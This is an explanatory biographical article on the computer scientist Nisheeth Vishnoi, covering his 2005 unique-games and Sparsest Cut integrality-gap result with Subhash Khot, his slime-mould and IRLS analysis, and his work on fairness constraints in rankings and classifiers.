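# Nisheeth Vishnoi: from theoretical computer science to algorithmic fairness at Yale

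## Career, posts and honours

Nisheeth K. Vishnoi is a theoretical computer scientist and the A. Bartlett Giamatti Professor of Computer Science at Yale University. He became known in 2005, when he and Subhash Khot disproved a conjecture about distances and the cutting of graphs (networks of points joined by lines). Since about 2016, much of his work has been on fairness and bias, both in algorithms and in how institutions select people. He wrote most of that work with the computer scientist L. Elisa Celis.

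The title of Vishnoi's chair can mislead anyone looking him up, because a colleague in the same department also held it. Abhishek Bhattacharjee, who designs computer hardware, taught at Yale from 2019 and was a Giamatti Professor of Computer Science before he left for Princeton in 2026, according to The American Bazaar's *Indian American professors Abhishek Bhattacharjee, Ravi Nath to join Princeton faculty* (2025).

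### Education and posts

Vishnoi studied computer science and engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay from 1995 to 1999, earning a B.Tech. He completed a PhD in Algorithms, Combinatorics and Optimization at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2004. XPRIZE's *Nisheeth Vishnoi* gives these dates. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Nisheeth K. Vishnoi* lists Richard Lipton as his PhD adviser.

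His thesis, *Theoretical aspects of randomization in computation* (2004), belongs to a branch of the field that studies how much an algorithm gains from making random choices. His 2003 paper with Lipton, for example, is about how to tell whether a complicated polynomial always equals zero. This is easy with randomness, because plugging random numbers into a polynomial that is not zero will almost always give a nonzero value. The paper's title refers to the much harder problem of doing the same without randomness.

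After his doctorate he worked at IBM Research and Microsoft Research, then joined the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) in Switzerland, where he was an associate professor. He also held visiting positions at the University of California, Berkeley, and its Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, according to *Prof. Nisheeth Vishnoi*, an IIT Bombay profile from his EPFL years. In India, he was an associate of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences (ICTS) in Bangalore and adjunct faculty at IIT Delhi and IIT Kanpur. He was at EPFL until at least 2016 and was a professor at Yale by the time the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made him a Fellow in 2019.

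### What the field studies

Theoretical computer science studies what computers can compute with limited time, memory or randomness. Its results are theorems about algorithms, and they hold on any machine. Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that efficient algorithms can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a "yes" answer, given evidence for it. Nobody has proved whether P and NP are the same class, though most researchers think they are not. An NP-hard problem has no efficient exact algorithm unless P = NP.

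NP-hard problems are common, so theorists look for ways to work around them. Suppose a town wants cameras at as few street corners as possible, but every street must have a camera on at least one end. This problem is NP-hard. If x = 1 for a corner with a camera and x = 0 for one without, the values at the two ends of each street must add up to at least 1, and the town wants the smallest total over all corners.

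A relaxation loosens a problem's constraints to make it easier to solve, and its solution bounds the answer to the original. Here the natural relaxation lets x be any number from 0 to 1, and efficient algorithms solve it exactly. Every real placement of cameras is also a solution to the relaxed problem, so the relaxed problem's best total is never more than the true minimum.

To turn the fractions back into cameras, the town puts one wherever x is at least ½. Every street then has a camera on at least one end, because two numbers below ½ cannot add up to 1. Rounding at most doubles any number, so the town buys at most twice as many cameras as it needs. This is an approximation algorithm, an efficient algorithm whose answer is guaranteed to be within a stated factor of the best one.

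This relaxation also limits what the approach can prove. If three streets form a triangle, the relaxation assigns ½ to each corner, for a total of 1.5, but the town needs 2 cameras. If streets join every pair of n corners, the relaxation's total is n/2 and the town needs n − 1 cameras, so the ratio approaches 2 as n grows. Nobody can therefore prove a factor better than 2 by comparing the number of cameras with this relaxation alone. The 2005 paper with Khot is about gaps of this kind in graph-cutting problems.

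Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to design algorithms that limit unequal treatment. The groups usually differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as gender or caste on which unequal treatment is a concern. In the abstract of a talk he gave at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics while at EPFL, Vishnoi said that designers of methods for classifying, ranking or summarizing data had traditionally maximized some form of utility, the numerical value of a person or item to whoever is choosing, without considering bias in the output. As a result, such methods can pass on the bias in their input or make it worse.

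One remedy is a fairness constraint, a limit that the designer adds to the optimization problem. For example, an image search for "doctor" might have to show at least four women among its first ten results. Unlike a relaxation, a fairness constraint tightens the problem, which can make an easy problem NP-hard. This is largely why a specialist in approximation could contribute to work on fairness.

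### Natural processes as algorithms

Between his work on graph cuts and his work on fairness, from about 2011 to 2016, Vishnoi spent much of his time analysing processes in nature as if someone had designed them to compute something, while continuing other work. These dates are based on the paper titles listed on *Nisheeth K. Vishnoi*, his page in dblp, a public bibliography of computer science. His ICTS profile from his years at EPFL describes the aim as insight into processes in nature and society that are "inherently computational".

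Evolution was the first of these. In 2012 Kushal Tripathi, Rajesh Balagam, Vishnoi and Narendra Dixit published *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*. The error threshold is the mutation rate above which a population can no longer keep its fittest genome, because copying errors destroy it faster than selection can restore it. If HIV does survive close to this threshold, a drug that slightly raised its mutation rate might push it past. Later papers studied evolution in the abstract, including *Evolutionary Dynamics in Finite Populations Mix Rapidly* (2016), written with Ioannis Panageas and Piyush Srivastava. Theorists say a random process "mixes" when it settles into its long-run pattern, and how fast this happens is a standard question about algorithms that draw random samples.

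Slime mould makes the best example, because the link to a known algorithm is short enough to write out. *Physarum polycephalum* is a single-celled organism that spreads as a web of tubes. In a maze with food at two points, the tubes along dead ends and detours wither while those on a short route thicken. Mathematical biologists model this with two rules:

- Fluid moves through the tubes as current moves through resistors, and a tube's resistance is its length divided by its thickness.
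- Each tube's thickness w drifts towards the amount of fluid it carries. If the flow is x, then w changes at the rate |x| − w.

Iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) is a method from statistics and signal processing. It is used to find, among all the solutions to a set of linear equations, the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value. Sums of squares are easier to minimize than sums of absolute values, so each step divides the square of each entry by the size of that entry in the current guess, minimizes the sum of these ratios, and uses the answer as the next guess. Once the guesses stop changing, each ratio is x²/|x|, which equals |x|, so the ratios add up to the total absolute value.

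The mould's fluid, like current in a network of resistors, settles into the pattern that minimizes the total of resistance times flow squared. A tube of length 1 and thickness w has resistance 1/w, so the fluid minimizes the sum of x²/w, where x is the flow through each tube. IRLS solves the same problem, with its last guess in place of the thickness. If the model advances in steps of size h, the new thickness is (1 − h)w + h|x|. When h = 1, the new thickness is the size of the last flow, and the model is exactly IRLS.

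One unit of fluid can flow through a direct tube of length 1 or a detour of length 2, and both tubes start equally thick. At first, 2/3 of the fluid takes the direct tube and 1/3 takes the detour. With h = 1, those fractions become the new thicknesses, so the next split is 4/5 and 1/5, then 8/9 and 1/9, and the flow through the detour approaches zero.

The equivalence is useful because the mould takes smaller steps. In plain IRLS, an entry that reaches zero stays there, even if the best solution needs it to be nonzero. When h is below 1, a tube loses at most a fraction h of its thickness in each step, so it never vanishes. This removes one obstacle to proving that the process converges to the right solution. Damian Straszak and Vishnoi posted *IRLS and Slime Mold: Equivalence and Convergence* in 2016, and a journal version followed in 2022. Working out the current in a network means solving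 a linear system of the form Lx = b, where the matrix L describes the graph. Vishnoi had published a monograph on fast ways to do this, *Lx = b*, in 2013.

He also tried to draw others into the area. He co-organized the first workshop on "Evolution and Computing" at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, and helped found *Off the Convex Path*, a blog on how nature and practice get round problems that look intractable in theory.

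### Theory alongside fairness, and the collaborators

Vishnoi continued to work on theory alongside fairness. In 2025 the *Journal of the ACM* published a paper by Oren Mangoubi and Vishnoi on private low-rank approximation. A covariance matrix records how the measurements in a data set vary together, and a low-rank approximation summarises it using a few main directions. Publishing this summary can reveal facts about individuals in the data, so the standard defence is to add random noise first. To study how much accuracy is lost, Mangoubi and Vishnoi used Dyson Brownian motion, which comes from mathematical physics and describes how a matrix's eigenvalues move as noise is gradually added. Vishnoi also co-authored papers on biased evaluation and on fair selection that year.

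Vishnoi's co-authors changed with his subjects. In the early 2000s he worked mainly with Lipton. In 2005 he began writing with Khot on the limits of approximation, and their joint papers continued for about a decade. Lorenzo Orecchia and Sushant Sachdeva worked with him on fast algorithms for graphs, mostly between 2008 and 2014. Sachdeva also co-wrote Vishnoi's second monograph, *Faster Algorithms via Approximation Theory*. Straszak was his main co-author during the slime mould work and also co-wrote some of the first fairness papers.

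Vishnoi's earliest joint paper with Celis on dblp is *How to be Fair and Diverse?*, from October 2016. Lingxiao Huang, Vijay Keswani and Anay Mehrotra joined the fairness work over the next three years. Mangoubi has worked with Vishnoi just as regularly since 2017, but on sampling, optimization and privacy, so the two lines of work have had largely different co-authors.

### Honours

| Year | Honour | Given for |
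|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Best Paper Award, FOCS | Work on the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 2006 | Pat Goldberg Memorial Award, IBM Research | Work on the Unique Games Conjecture |
| 2011 | Young Scientist Medal, Indian National Science Academy | |
| 2016 | Young Alumni Achievers Award, IIT Bombay | |
| 2019 | Best Technical Paper, ACM FAT* | |
| 2019 | Machine Learning Research Award, Amazon | "Towards controlling bias in machine learning" |
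| 2019 | Fellow of the ACM | Theory and its connections with other fields |
| 2020 | Amazon Research Award | "Fair and error-resilient algorithms for AI and ML" |
| 2026 class | Fellow of the IEEE | Algorithms, optimization and fairness |

FOCS, the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, is one of the two leading conferences in the theory of computing. Khot's Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to solve a certain kind of puzzle, even approximately. FAT*, now called FAccT, is the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Vishnoi had two papers there in 2019, both with Celis, one on polarization in personalized feeds and one on classification with fairness constraints. The project titles in the table come from Amazon Science's *Nisheeth Vishnoi*.

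Vishnoi is a fellow of both the ACM and the IEEE. The ACM chose him for "contributions to theoretical computer science and its connections with mathematics, sciences, and social sciences", ICTS reported. The IEEE, the engineers' society, later cited him "for contributions to algorithms, optimization, and fairness in decision-making", as quoted in Yale Alumni Magazine's *School of engineering and applied science*. Only the IEEE's citation mentions fairness. The ACM's covers it at most as part of the "connections" with social sciences, although he published at least five papers on the subject in 2019 alone. This difference is weak evidence, since each citation is a single phrase and the two societies serve different members. But the IEEE's citation lists fairness alongside algorithms and optimization, which matches how he had been dividing his time.

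## The 2005 paper with Subhash Khot on unique games and graph cuts

The input to the Sparsest Cut problem is a graph and a list of demand pairs, which are pairs of vertices (points of the graph) that a split should separate. The goal is to split the vertices into two groups with the lowest possible sparsity, which is the number of edges (links between vertices) the split cuts divided by the number of demand pairs it separates.

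Suppose eight offices form two groups of four. A cable joins every two offices within a group, one more cable joins the groups, and every pair of offices is a demand pair. Cutting the cable between the groups separates 16 pairs, for a sparsity of 1/16. Isolating an office not on that cable cuts three cables and separates seven pairs, for a sparsity of 3/7. Theorists call the problem uniform when every pair is a demand pair, as here. In the general problem, the demand pairs can be any pairs.

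Sparsest Cut is NP-hard, but approximate answers are useful because many graph algorithms divide a graph into weakly connected parts and work on each separately. In 2005 Khot and Vishnoi, who was then at IBM Research, disproved a conjecture that would have led to a constant-factor approximation algorithm. They published the full version of their prize-winning conference paper in 2013 as *The Unique Games Conjecture, Integrality Gap for Cut Problems*.

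### The relaxation

We can represent a split by placing each vertex at one of two points a distance of 1 apart. The squared distance between two vertices is then 1 if the split separates them and 0 otherwise. The sum of squared distances over the edges is the number of edges cut, and the sum over the demand pairs is the number of pairs separated.

In the mid-1990s, Michel Goemans and Nathan Linial proposed a relaxation that minimizes the same ratio but lets the n vertices go anywhere in n-dimensional space. For any three vertices a, b and c, the squared distance from a to c must still be at most the squared distance from a to b plus the squared distance from b to c. Every split obeys this rule, because a split that separates a from c must also separate b from one of them. The relaxation is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem over vectors that efficient algorithms can solve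 to any desired accuracy.

Squared distances often break the triangle inequality. Points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, and 4 is more than 1 + 1. They satisfy it when no three points form an angle above 90 degrees, as with the corners of a cube. Mathematicians call a set of squared Euclidean distances that satisfies it a negative type metric.

The integrality gap of a relaxation is the largest possible ratio between the true best value and the relaxation's best value. For the camera problem in the previous section, the gap approaches 2 as the graph grows. For Sparsest Cut, it depends on how much negative type metrics can differ from ℓ1 metrics, another kind of distance.

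### The Goemans–Linial conjecture

The ℓ1 distance between two points is the sum of the differences in their coordinates, like the distance someone walks on a street grid. Along a single coordinate, the points lie in a row, and the distance between any two is the total length of the gaps separating them. Each gap splits the points into those on its left and those on its right, so an ℓ1 distance is a weighted sum of splits. If the ratio of edges to demand pairs for the whole sum is r, at least one split has a sparsity of r or less. If every split had a sparsity above r, the ratio for the whole sum would also be above r.

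So if the relaxation's answer is an ℓ1 metric, it yields a split as good as the relaxation's value. Otherwise, one can embed the answer in an ℓ1 space by assigning each vertex a point so that the distances change as little as possible. The embedding has distortion D if, after rescaling, no distance shrinks and none grows by more than a factor of D. Some split then has a sparsity of at most D times the relaxation's value.

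The Goemans–Linial conjecture was that one constant C would be enough for every negative type metric, however many points it had. Solving the relaxation would then have estimated the best sparsity to within a factor of C. The conjecture would also have helped with other cut problems, many of which amount to optimizing over ℓ1 metrics. That is NP-hard in general, whereas optimizing over negative type metrics is easy. Khot and Vishnoi add that the conjecture might have led to an algorithm for the camera problem with a factor better than 2.

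Until 2005 the evidence for the conjecture looked fairly good. Jean Bourgain had proved that any metric on n points embeds into ℓ1 with distortion of order log n, and Sanjeev Arora, James Lee and Assaf Naor lowered this to about √(log n) · log log n for negative type metrics. Nobody had found a negative type metric that needed much distortion. Goemans had reached 1.024 with the Leech lattice, a very symmetrical arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, and the largest distortion known to be necessary was 10/9, for a metric that Santosh Vempala found by computer search. But counterexamples were hard to find, because the usual ways of building negative type metrics tended to give ones that embed into ℓ1 exactly or with little distortion.

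### The Unique Games Conjecture

Khot and Vishnoi's counterexample came from a different subject. In a unique games problem, each variable takes one of N labels, and each constraint links two variables. Once one variable has a label, exactly one label for the other satisfies the constraint. For example, the labels could be the hours on a clock, and a constraint could require one variable to be three hours ahead of the other.

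If some labelling satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by trying each label for one variable and following the constraints from there, since each label determines the next. If the best labelling breaks even 1% of the constraints, this method can fail, because following one broken constraint gives wrong labels to the variables after it.

Khot conjectured in 2002 that for any small ε and δ, there is a number of labels for which it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games where some labelling satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the constraints from those where no labelling satisfies more than a δ fraction. Nobody had proved this by 2005, and Khot and Vishnoi wrote that the conjecture "may very well be false".

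### The proof

Khot and Vishnoi proved that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, general Sparsest Cut is NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. Shuchi Chawla and colleagues proved this independently. Khot and Vishnoi's proof is a reduction that turns any unique games problem into a graph with demand pairs. It replaces each variable with a block of 2^N points, one for each string of N plus and minus signs. If a constraint links variables u and v, the reduction reorders the positions in u's strings to match v's labels, then joins strings in the two blocks that are the same except for a small fraction p of flipped signs. The demand pairs lie inside blocks, so a cut separates them only if it divides blocks.

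A labelling that satisfies most constraints gives a split that cuts few edges. If u has label i, each string in u's block goes on the side given by its i-th sign. Where the labels satisfy a constraint, the split cuts only the edges where that sign flips, a fraction p of them.

Splits that use many positions cut more edges. For example, the majority split sorts long strings by whether they have more pluses or minuses. If p is 1%, it cuts about 6% of the edges, 6 times as many as the one-position split. If p is 0.01%, it cuts about 0.6%, which is 64 times as many. A theorem of Bourgain's implies that a split that cuts few edges must depend mostly on a few positions in many of the blocks. Those positions are labels, and choosing among them gives a labelling that satisfies a fair share of the constraints. If no labelling does that, no split can cut so few edges.

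The Goemans–Linial conjecture would imply a constant-factor approximation algorithm for Sparsest Cut, but the Unique Games Conjecture would make such an approximation NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, the two conjectures could not both be true.

Khot and Vishnoi next built a unique games problem for which a relaxation gives an almost perfect score, even though any actual labeling satisfies only a small fraction of the constraints. The relaxation gives each variable N perpendicular vectors, one per label, and scores each constraint by how closely the matching vectors of its two variables line up.

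Khot and Vishnoi group all strings of N signs, where N is a power of 2, into families of N. For N = 4, a string's family consists of its products, sign by sign, with the patterns ++++, +−+−, ++−− and +−−+. These products are perpendicular to one another as vectors. Each family is a variable, and its members are the labels. If two strings differ in only a few signs, a constraint links their families by matching the products that use the same pattern. Multiplying two strings by the same pattern does not change where they differ, so all the matched pairs are equally close. The relaxation can use the strings themselves, scaled to length 1, as its vectors. It then scores at least 1 − η, where η is small and depends on how many signs may differ.

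A labelling chooses one string from each family, or 1/N of all the strings. Flipping a few random signs in a chosen string almost never produces another chosen string. Khot and Vishnoi proved that no labelling satisfies more than 1/N^η of the constraints. With η = 0.01 and N = 2^1000, the relaxation scores at least 99%, but every labelling satisfies less than 0.1% of the constraints.

Finally, they applied the reduction to this problem. This produced a graph in which every useful split cuts many edges, since a split that cut few would give a labelling that does not exist. The relaxation for Sparsest Cut, however, has a solution with a low objective value, which they built from the vectors above. The point for variable u and sign string x is roughly the sum of u's N vectors, with each vector's sign taken from x. Points joined by an edge are close together because both their strings and their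 vectors nearly agree. Opposite strings give opposite points, so the demand pairs are far apart on average.

The hard part was making the squared distances obey the triangle inequality. Khot and Vishnoi replaced the vectors with tensor powers, an operation that raises the inner product of two unit vectors to a chosen power. An eighth power turns 0.99 into about 0.92 but 0.5 into about 0.004, so near neighbours stay close while everything else becomes almost perpendicular. They used an eighth power for the original vectors and then another power for the sums. For the sums they suggest 2^240 + 1, which is odd and so keeps opposite points opposite. They checked the inequality by brute force, which they call an unsatisfactory part of the proof because it gives little intuition for why the inequality holds.

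The proof does not assume the Unique Games Conjecture, under which some unique games problems are hard for every efficient algorithm. It needs only one family of problems on which one relaxation does badly, and Khot and Vishnoi built that family explicitly. The reduction, a theorem about how labellings relate to splits, holds however hard unique games are.

### The size of the bound and what followed

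Khot and Vishnoi proved that for any δ > 0 and all large enough n, some negative type metric on n points needs distortion of at least (log log n)^(1/6−δ) to embed into ℓ1. The double logarithm appears because the graph in their construction has about 4^N points, while the gap depends on log N, which is close to log log n.

The bound grows extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore δ, it reaches 2 only when log log n = 64, so n = 2^(2^64), a number with more than five billion billion digits. The bound is therefore no help for any graph that fits in a computer. But it grows without limit, which disproves the conjecture that one constant works for every n.

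Robert Krauthgamer and Yuval Rabani later used a similar construction to raise the bound for the general problem to order log log n. Lee and Naor, followed by Jeff Cheeger, Bruce Kleiner and Naor, then raised it to a fixed power of log n with a different metric, based on the geometry of the Heisenberg group.

Chang, Naor and Ren proved in *Optimal Rounding for Sparsest Cut* (2025) that the integrality gap is at most of order √(log n). This matches a lower bound that was already known, so the exact growth rate is now known. Their result also gives the best efficient approximation algorithm known for the general problem. If we ignore constants, √(log n) is 8 at n = 2^64, while the 2005 bound is about 1.35.

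The uniform problem needed separate work because every pair is a demand pair, which rules out the trick of placing demand pairs inside blocks. Arora, Satish Rao and Umesh Vazirani had proved that the uniform gap is at most of order √(log n) and conjectured that it is constant. In 2006 Nikhil Devanur, Khot, Rishi Saket and Vishnoi disproved the conjecture with a lower bound of order log log n. Daniel Kane and Raghu Meka later improved the lower bound to 2 raised to a constant times √(log log n), which grows faster than any power of log log n but slower than any fixed power of log n. This may no longer be the best bound, because OpenAI released AI-generated proofs in October 2026 that include new results on gaps for the uniform problem.

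The method has probably mattered more than the original bound. Khot and Vishnoi suggest reading the paper as a way to translate hardness results based on unique games into integrality gaps. In the conference version, they also applied the method to Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. They showed that adding triangle inequalities to the standard relaxation does not reduce its gap. Prasad Raghavendra later found a translation in the opposite direction, from gaps to hardness, for every constraint satisfaction problem, a class that includes Max-Cut and unique games. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true and P ≠ NP, a basic semidefinite relaxation gives the best approximation factor that any efficient algorithm can guarantee for these problems.

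### Easy cases, and the proof of the conjecture

Because so much depended on the conjecture, theorists wanted to know which unique games problems could be hard. Random constraints on a random graph are a natural first guess. Random graphs are usually expanders, meaning that every set of up to half the vertices has many edges leaving it.

In 2008 Arora, Khot, Alexandra Kolla, David Steurer, Madhur Tulsiani and Vishnoi ruled this guess out in *Unique Games on Expanding Constraint Graphs are Easy*. If the graph expands well and some labelling satisfies nearly all the constraints, their algorithm finds one that satisfies most of them. It starts from the relaxation, whose vectors nearly line up across most constraints. In an expander, if vectors are close across typical edges, they are also close for typical pairs of distant vertices. The algorithm can therefore pick a label at one vertex and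 give every other vertex the label whose vector is nearest to that label's vector.

The problem Khot and Vishnoi built in 2005 is not a good enough expander for this to work. Every pattern begins with a plus, so all members of a family share a first sign. Sorting the families by that sign splits the graph in half and cuts only the few edges that join families with different first signs. The 2008 result was evidence against the simplest hard cases, but the conjecture could still be true.

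The conjecture is true. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, and Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) listed a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among them. The proof gives an efficient reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, to unique games, for every ε and δ below ½. It has a formal version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reported that rumours of the proof had already led Dor Minzer of MIT and two co-authors to rush out a result on a related problem.

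The 2005 reduction represents each label by a split of all 2^N sign strings, an encoding known as the long code. The new proof encodes labels differently. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof, said the model's paper uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction. She also found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to Aaronson (2026) in *The Mathocalypse*.

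The proof removes the condition from Khot and Vishnoi's hardness theorem. General Sparsest Cut is now NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor, so unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm of any kind can achieve the approximation that the Goemans–Linial conjecture would have implied. In *OpenAI Math Collection*, Fortnow (2026) also lists a separate proof from the release that the camera problem, which theorists call Vertex Cover, is NP-hard to approximate within any fixed factor below 2. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can improve on the simple rounding method's factor of 2 by any fixed amount.

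## Fairness as a constraint on rankings, classifiers and elections

Vishnoi's work on fairness began at EPFL in 2016 with the problem of choosing a few images from a large collection. The usual aim is to choose images that look as different from one another as possible. Vishnoi and three co-authors asked in *How to be Fair and Diverse?* (Celis, Deshpande and colleagues, 2016) whether such a sample would also be balanced between groups of people.

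The standard method describes each image by a vector of visual features. It picks a set of images with a probability proportional to the squared volume of the box that their vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, the squared volume is 1 if they are perpendicular but only 1/4 if the angle between them is 30 degrees, so a pair of images with nothing in common is four times as likely to be picked as a pair that look alike. Celis and colleagues kept these probabilities but allowed only sets that contained a required number of images from each group.

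They tested this on the top 200 Google image results for "Scientist Male" and the top 200 for "Scientist Female". The standard method gave samples that were less balanced by gender than random ones. Requiring equal numbers of men and women fixed this without a significant loss of visual variety. In another test, which added painters, they removed most of the men from the collection. The requirement then reduced variety, because half the sample had to come from the few remaining images of men.

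The four authors attributed their interest to recent cases of bias in algorithms, which were taking over decisions in education, recruitment, banking and the courts. Vishnoi gave concrete examples in 2017 to the Indian news site Livemint, whose article survives as a repost, gotcha!'s *When artificial intelligence goes wrong*. One was Beauty.AI, an online beauty contest judged by algorithms. About 6,000 people from more than 100 countries sent in photos. Nearly all of the 44 winners were white and only one had dark skin, according to a Guardian report that Haverford College quotes. The algorithm had learned from the winners of past contests, and Vishnoi called the result "a classic example of bias creeping into an algorithm". He also worried that personalized feeds show a reader with a slight preference for one politician more and more articles that confirm it, and that these articles then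 change the reader's views. Celis told Livemint that the cause was careless design, not malice.

According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Vishnoi co-founded the Computation, Nature, and Society ThinkTank at EPFL. At Yale, he and Celis founded the Computation and Society Initiative. The biographies that mention the Initiative are undated, so it may no longer be active. Controlling Bias, a website for the group's work on fairness, lists 34 papers from 2016 to 2024, 22 of them with Vishnoi as an author. The A+ Alliance, a coalition that works against gender bias in algorithms, includes him in its Global Directory, but his entry doesn't list an advisory role.

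### Limits on a ranking

In most of these papers, Vishnoi and his coauthors add fairness constraints to an existing problem without changing its objective, such as the total value of a page of search results. They then prove how well an efficient algorithm can solve the constrained problem.

One alternative to a limit, which applies whatever the items' values are, is to reward variety in the objective. But *Ranking with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi, 2017) points out that if one group's items have much higher values than the rest, they can outweigh the reward and still fill the list.

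Their algorithm takes as input the value of each item in each position, the groups each item belongs to, and the limits, which can differ for the top 1, the top 2, the top 3 and so on. Suppose the items in group A are worth 10, 9, 8 and 7, those in group B are worth 6 and 5, and the list has four places. Without limits, the best list contains only A items and is worth 34. If at most two items may come from A, the best list is 10, 9, 6 and 5, which is worth 30.

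This list still has both B items at the bottom, where fewer people will look. Adding a second limit of at most one A item in the top two changes the order to 10, 6, 9, 5. The total is still 30, but in most real rankings an item is worth more near the top. If we multiply the values in the four positions by 4, 3, 2 and 1, the list without limits scores 90, the list with only the overall limit scores 84, and the list with both limits scores 81.

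When each item belongs to only one group and all the limits are maximums, a simple algorithm finds the best ranking. It fills the positions from the top down, each time choosing the most valuable remaining item that breaks no limit. This works for common ways of scoring a ranking, in which putting a better item above a worse one never lowers the total.

Celis and colleagues also studied a relaxation that can split an item between several positions. Some corners of the set of relaxed solutions split items, but at least one of the best solutions does not, so the relaxation's best value equals that of the best ranking without splitting, unlike in the camera problem. If the limits include minimums, a slower algorithm still finds the best ranking.

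The problem becomes much harder when groups overlap, as they do when the limits cover gender, ethnicity and age. If items can belong to three or more groups, it is NP-hard even to tell whether any ranking meets the limits. To see why, suppose we have a list of possible three-person teams and want to choose 20 that have no members in common, which is a known NP-hard problem. We can turn this into a ranking problem by making each team an item and each person a group, with a limit of one item per group. A ranking of 20 items that meets the limits is then a solution to the team problem.

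Celis and colleagues got round this by assuming that plenty of items could always go in the next position without breaking a limit. This is realistic for web search, where pages far outnumber the places on the first screen. Under this assumption, if no item belongs to more than Δ groups, their algorithm guarantees at least 1/(Δ + 2) of the best possible value and exceeds each limit by at most a factor of 2.

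The algorithm goes through all pairs of an item and a position, from the most valuable to the least, and accepts each pair that fits with those it has already accepted. Accepting a pair can rule out at most Δ + 2 pairs from the best ranking: one with the same item, one with the same position, and one for each of the item's groups. None of these is worth more than the accepted pair. A second round fills the empty positions and applies the limits afresh, so a group's final count can reach twice its limit.

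For Δ = 3, the guarantee is only a fifth of the best value. No efficient algorithm can do much better as Δ grows, because it is NP-hard to get within a factor of order Δ/log Δ. The doubled limits are a more practical problem. If at most five of the top ten may be men, the doubled limit allows all ten to be men and so has no effect. Celis and colleagues acknowledge this but expect large violations to be rare, because these come from valuable items that belong to many groups.

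They also warn against applying the method to people without further thought. In the example above, the A item worth 8 loses its place to a B item worth 5. This may not matter for web pages, but a job applicant could reasonably object, at least if the values are accurate. The next section covers biased values.

### One algorithm for many measures of fairness

A classifier sorts people into "yes" and "no", for example by predicting who will repay a loan. Researchers measure its fairness by comparing some rate between groups. This could be the share of each group that gets a "yes", the false positive rate (the share of those who should get a "no" that get a "yes"), or the false discovery rate (the share of "yes" answers that are wrong). Earlier algorithms mostly handled one or two such measures each. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents a single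 algorithm that takes the measure as an input and handles all 11 listed in the paper.

The user sets a minimum for the ratio between the lowest group's rate and the highest group's rate. A minimum of 0.8, for example, matches the 80% rule, a common rule of thumb for discrimination. Limits on ratios are hard to optimize under directly, so the algorithm solves a series of simpler problems, each of which requires every group's rate to lie in a fixed range. One range might run from 40% to about 51%, and the next from 41% to about 52.5%. With a minimum of 0.8 and steps of one percentage point, the algorithm solves 80 of these problems and keeps the most accurate classifier.

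Fixed ranges also make the false discovery rate manageable. This rate, the share of "yes" answers that are wrong, is difficult to handle because the classifier affects both the numerator and the denominator. But capping the rate at 20% is the same as requiring the number of wrong "yes" answers to be at most 0.2 times the number of all "yes" answers, which is a linear condition. Celis and colleagues wrote that their framework was the first to handle measures of this kind with a proven guarantee.

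Each of the simpler problems has a neat solution. Without limits, the most accurate classifier outputs "yes" when the probability that "yes" is correct exceeds ½. The most accurate classifier that satisfies the limits adds a correction to that probability before applying the same threshold. If the classifier's inputs include each person's group and the limits concern the share of "yes" outputs, this is equivalent to using a different threshold for each group. If the inputs don't include the group, the correction depends on how likely someone with that person's other characteristics is to belong to each group. An efficient algorithm can find the right corrections, given a good estimate of how often each combination of characteristics, group and outcome occurs.

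The main test used the Adult data set, which has census-style records of 45,222 people. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the groups compared are men and women. A ratio of 1 would mean equal rates for both groups.

| Limit on | Accuracy | Ratio of "yes" rates | Ratio of false discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| "Yes" rates | 77% | 0.89 | 0.46 |
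| False discovery rates | 83% | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| Both | 44% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Celis and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy from fairness constraints as often small. But only about 24% of the people in this data set earn over $50,000, so always answering "no" would be right about 76% of the time. The limit on "yes" rates removes most of the classifier's advantage over this rule, and with both limits the classifier is far less accurate than the rule.

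The algorithm had mixed results on two smaller tests. On German credit data, it reached a false discovery ratio of about 0.99, against 0.85 for the best rival. On data about criminal offenders with risk scores from a program called COMPAS, it reached about 0.80, while a rival reached 0.98. Celis and colleagues attribute the COMPAS result to the poor fit of the simple statistical model they used to estimate the data's distribution.

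The table also shows two measures of fairness in conflict, since equalizing the "yes" rates made the false discovery rates much less equal. Better algorithms cannot always avoid this. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. A lender who predicted perfectly would approve 50 and 20. To approve 35 from each group instead, the lender must refuse at least 15 people in the first group who would repay and approve at least 15 in the second who would not. Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, had already studied other conflicts between fairness measures. Mathematics can show that a conflict exists and how much accuracy each choice loses, but not which measure a bank or a court should choose.

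According to the A+ Alliance's directory, IBM uses the classification work in its fairness toolkit, AI Fairness 360. This makes the method easier to apply, but does not mean that any bank or employer has relied on it. The same entry describes the group as ready to pilot its work outside the laboratory, which suggests that most of it had not yet been piloted there.

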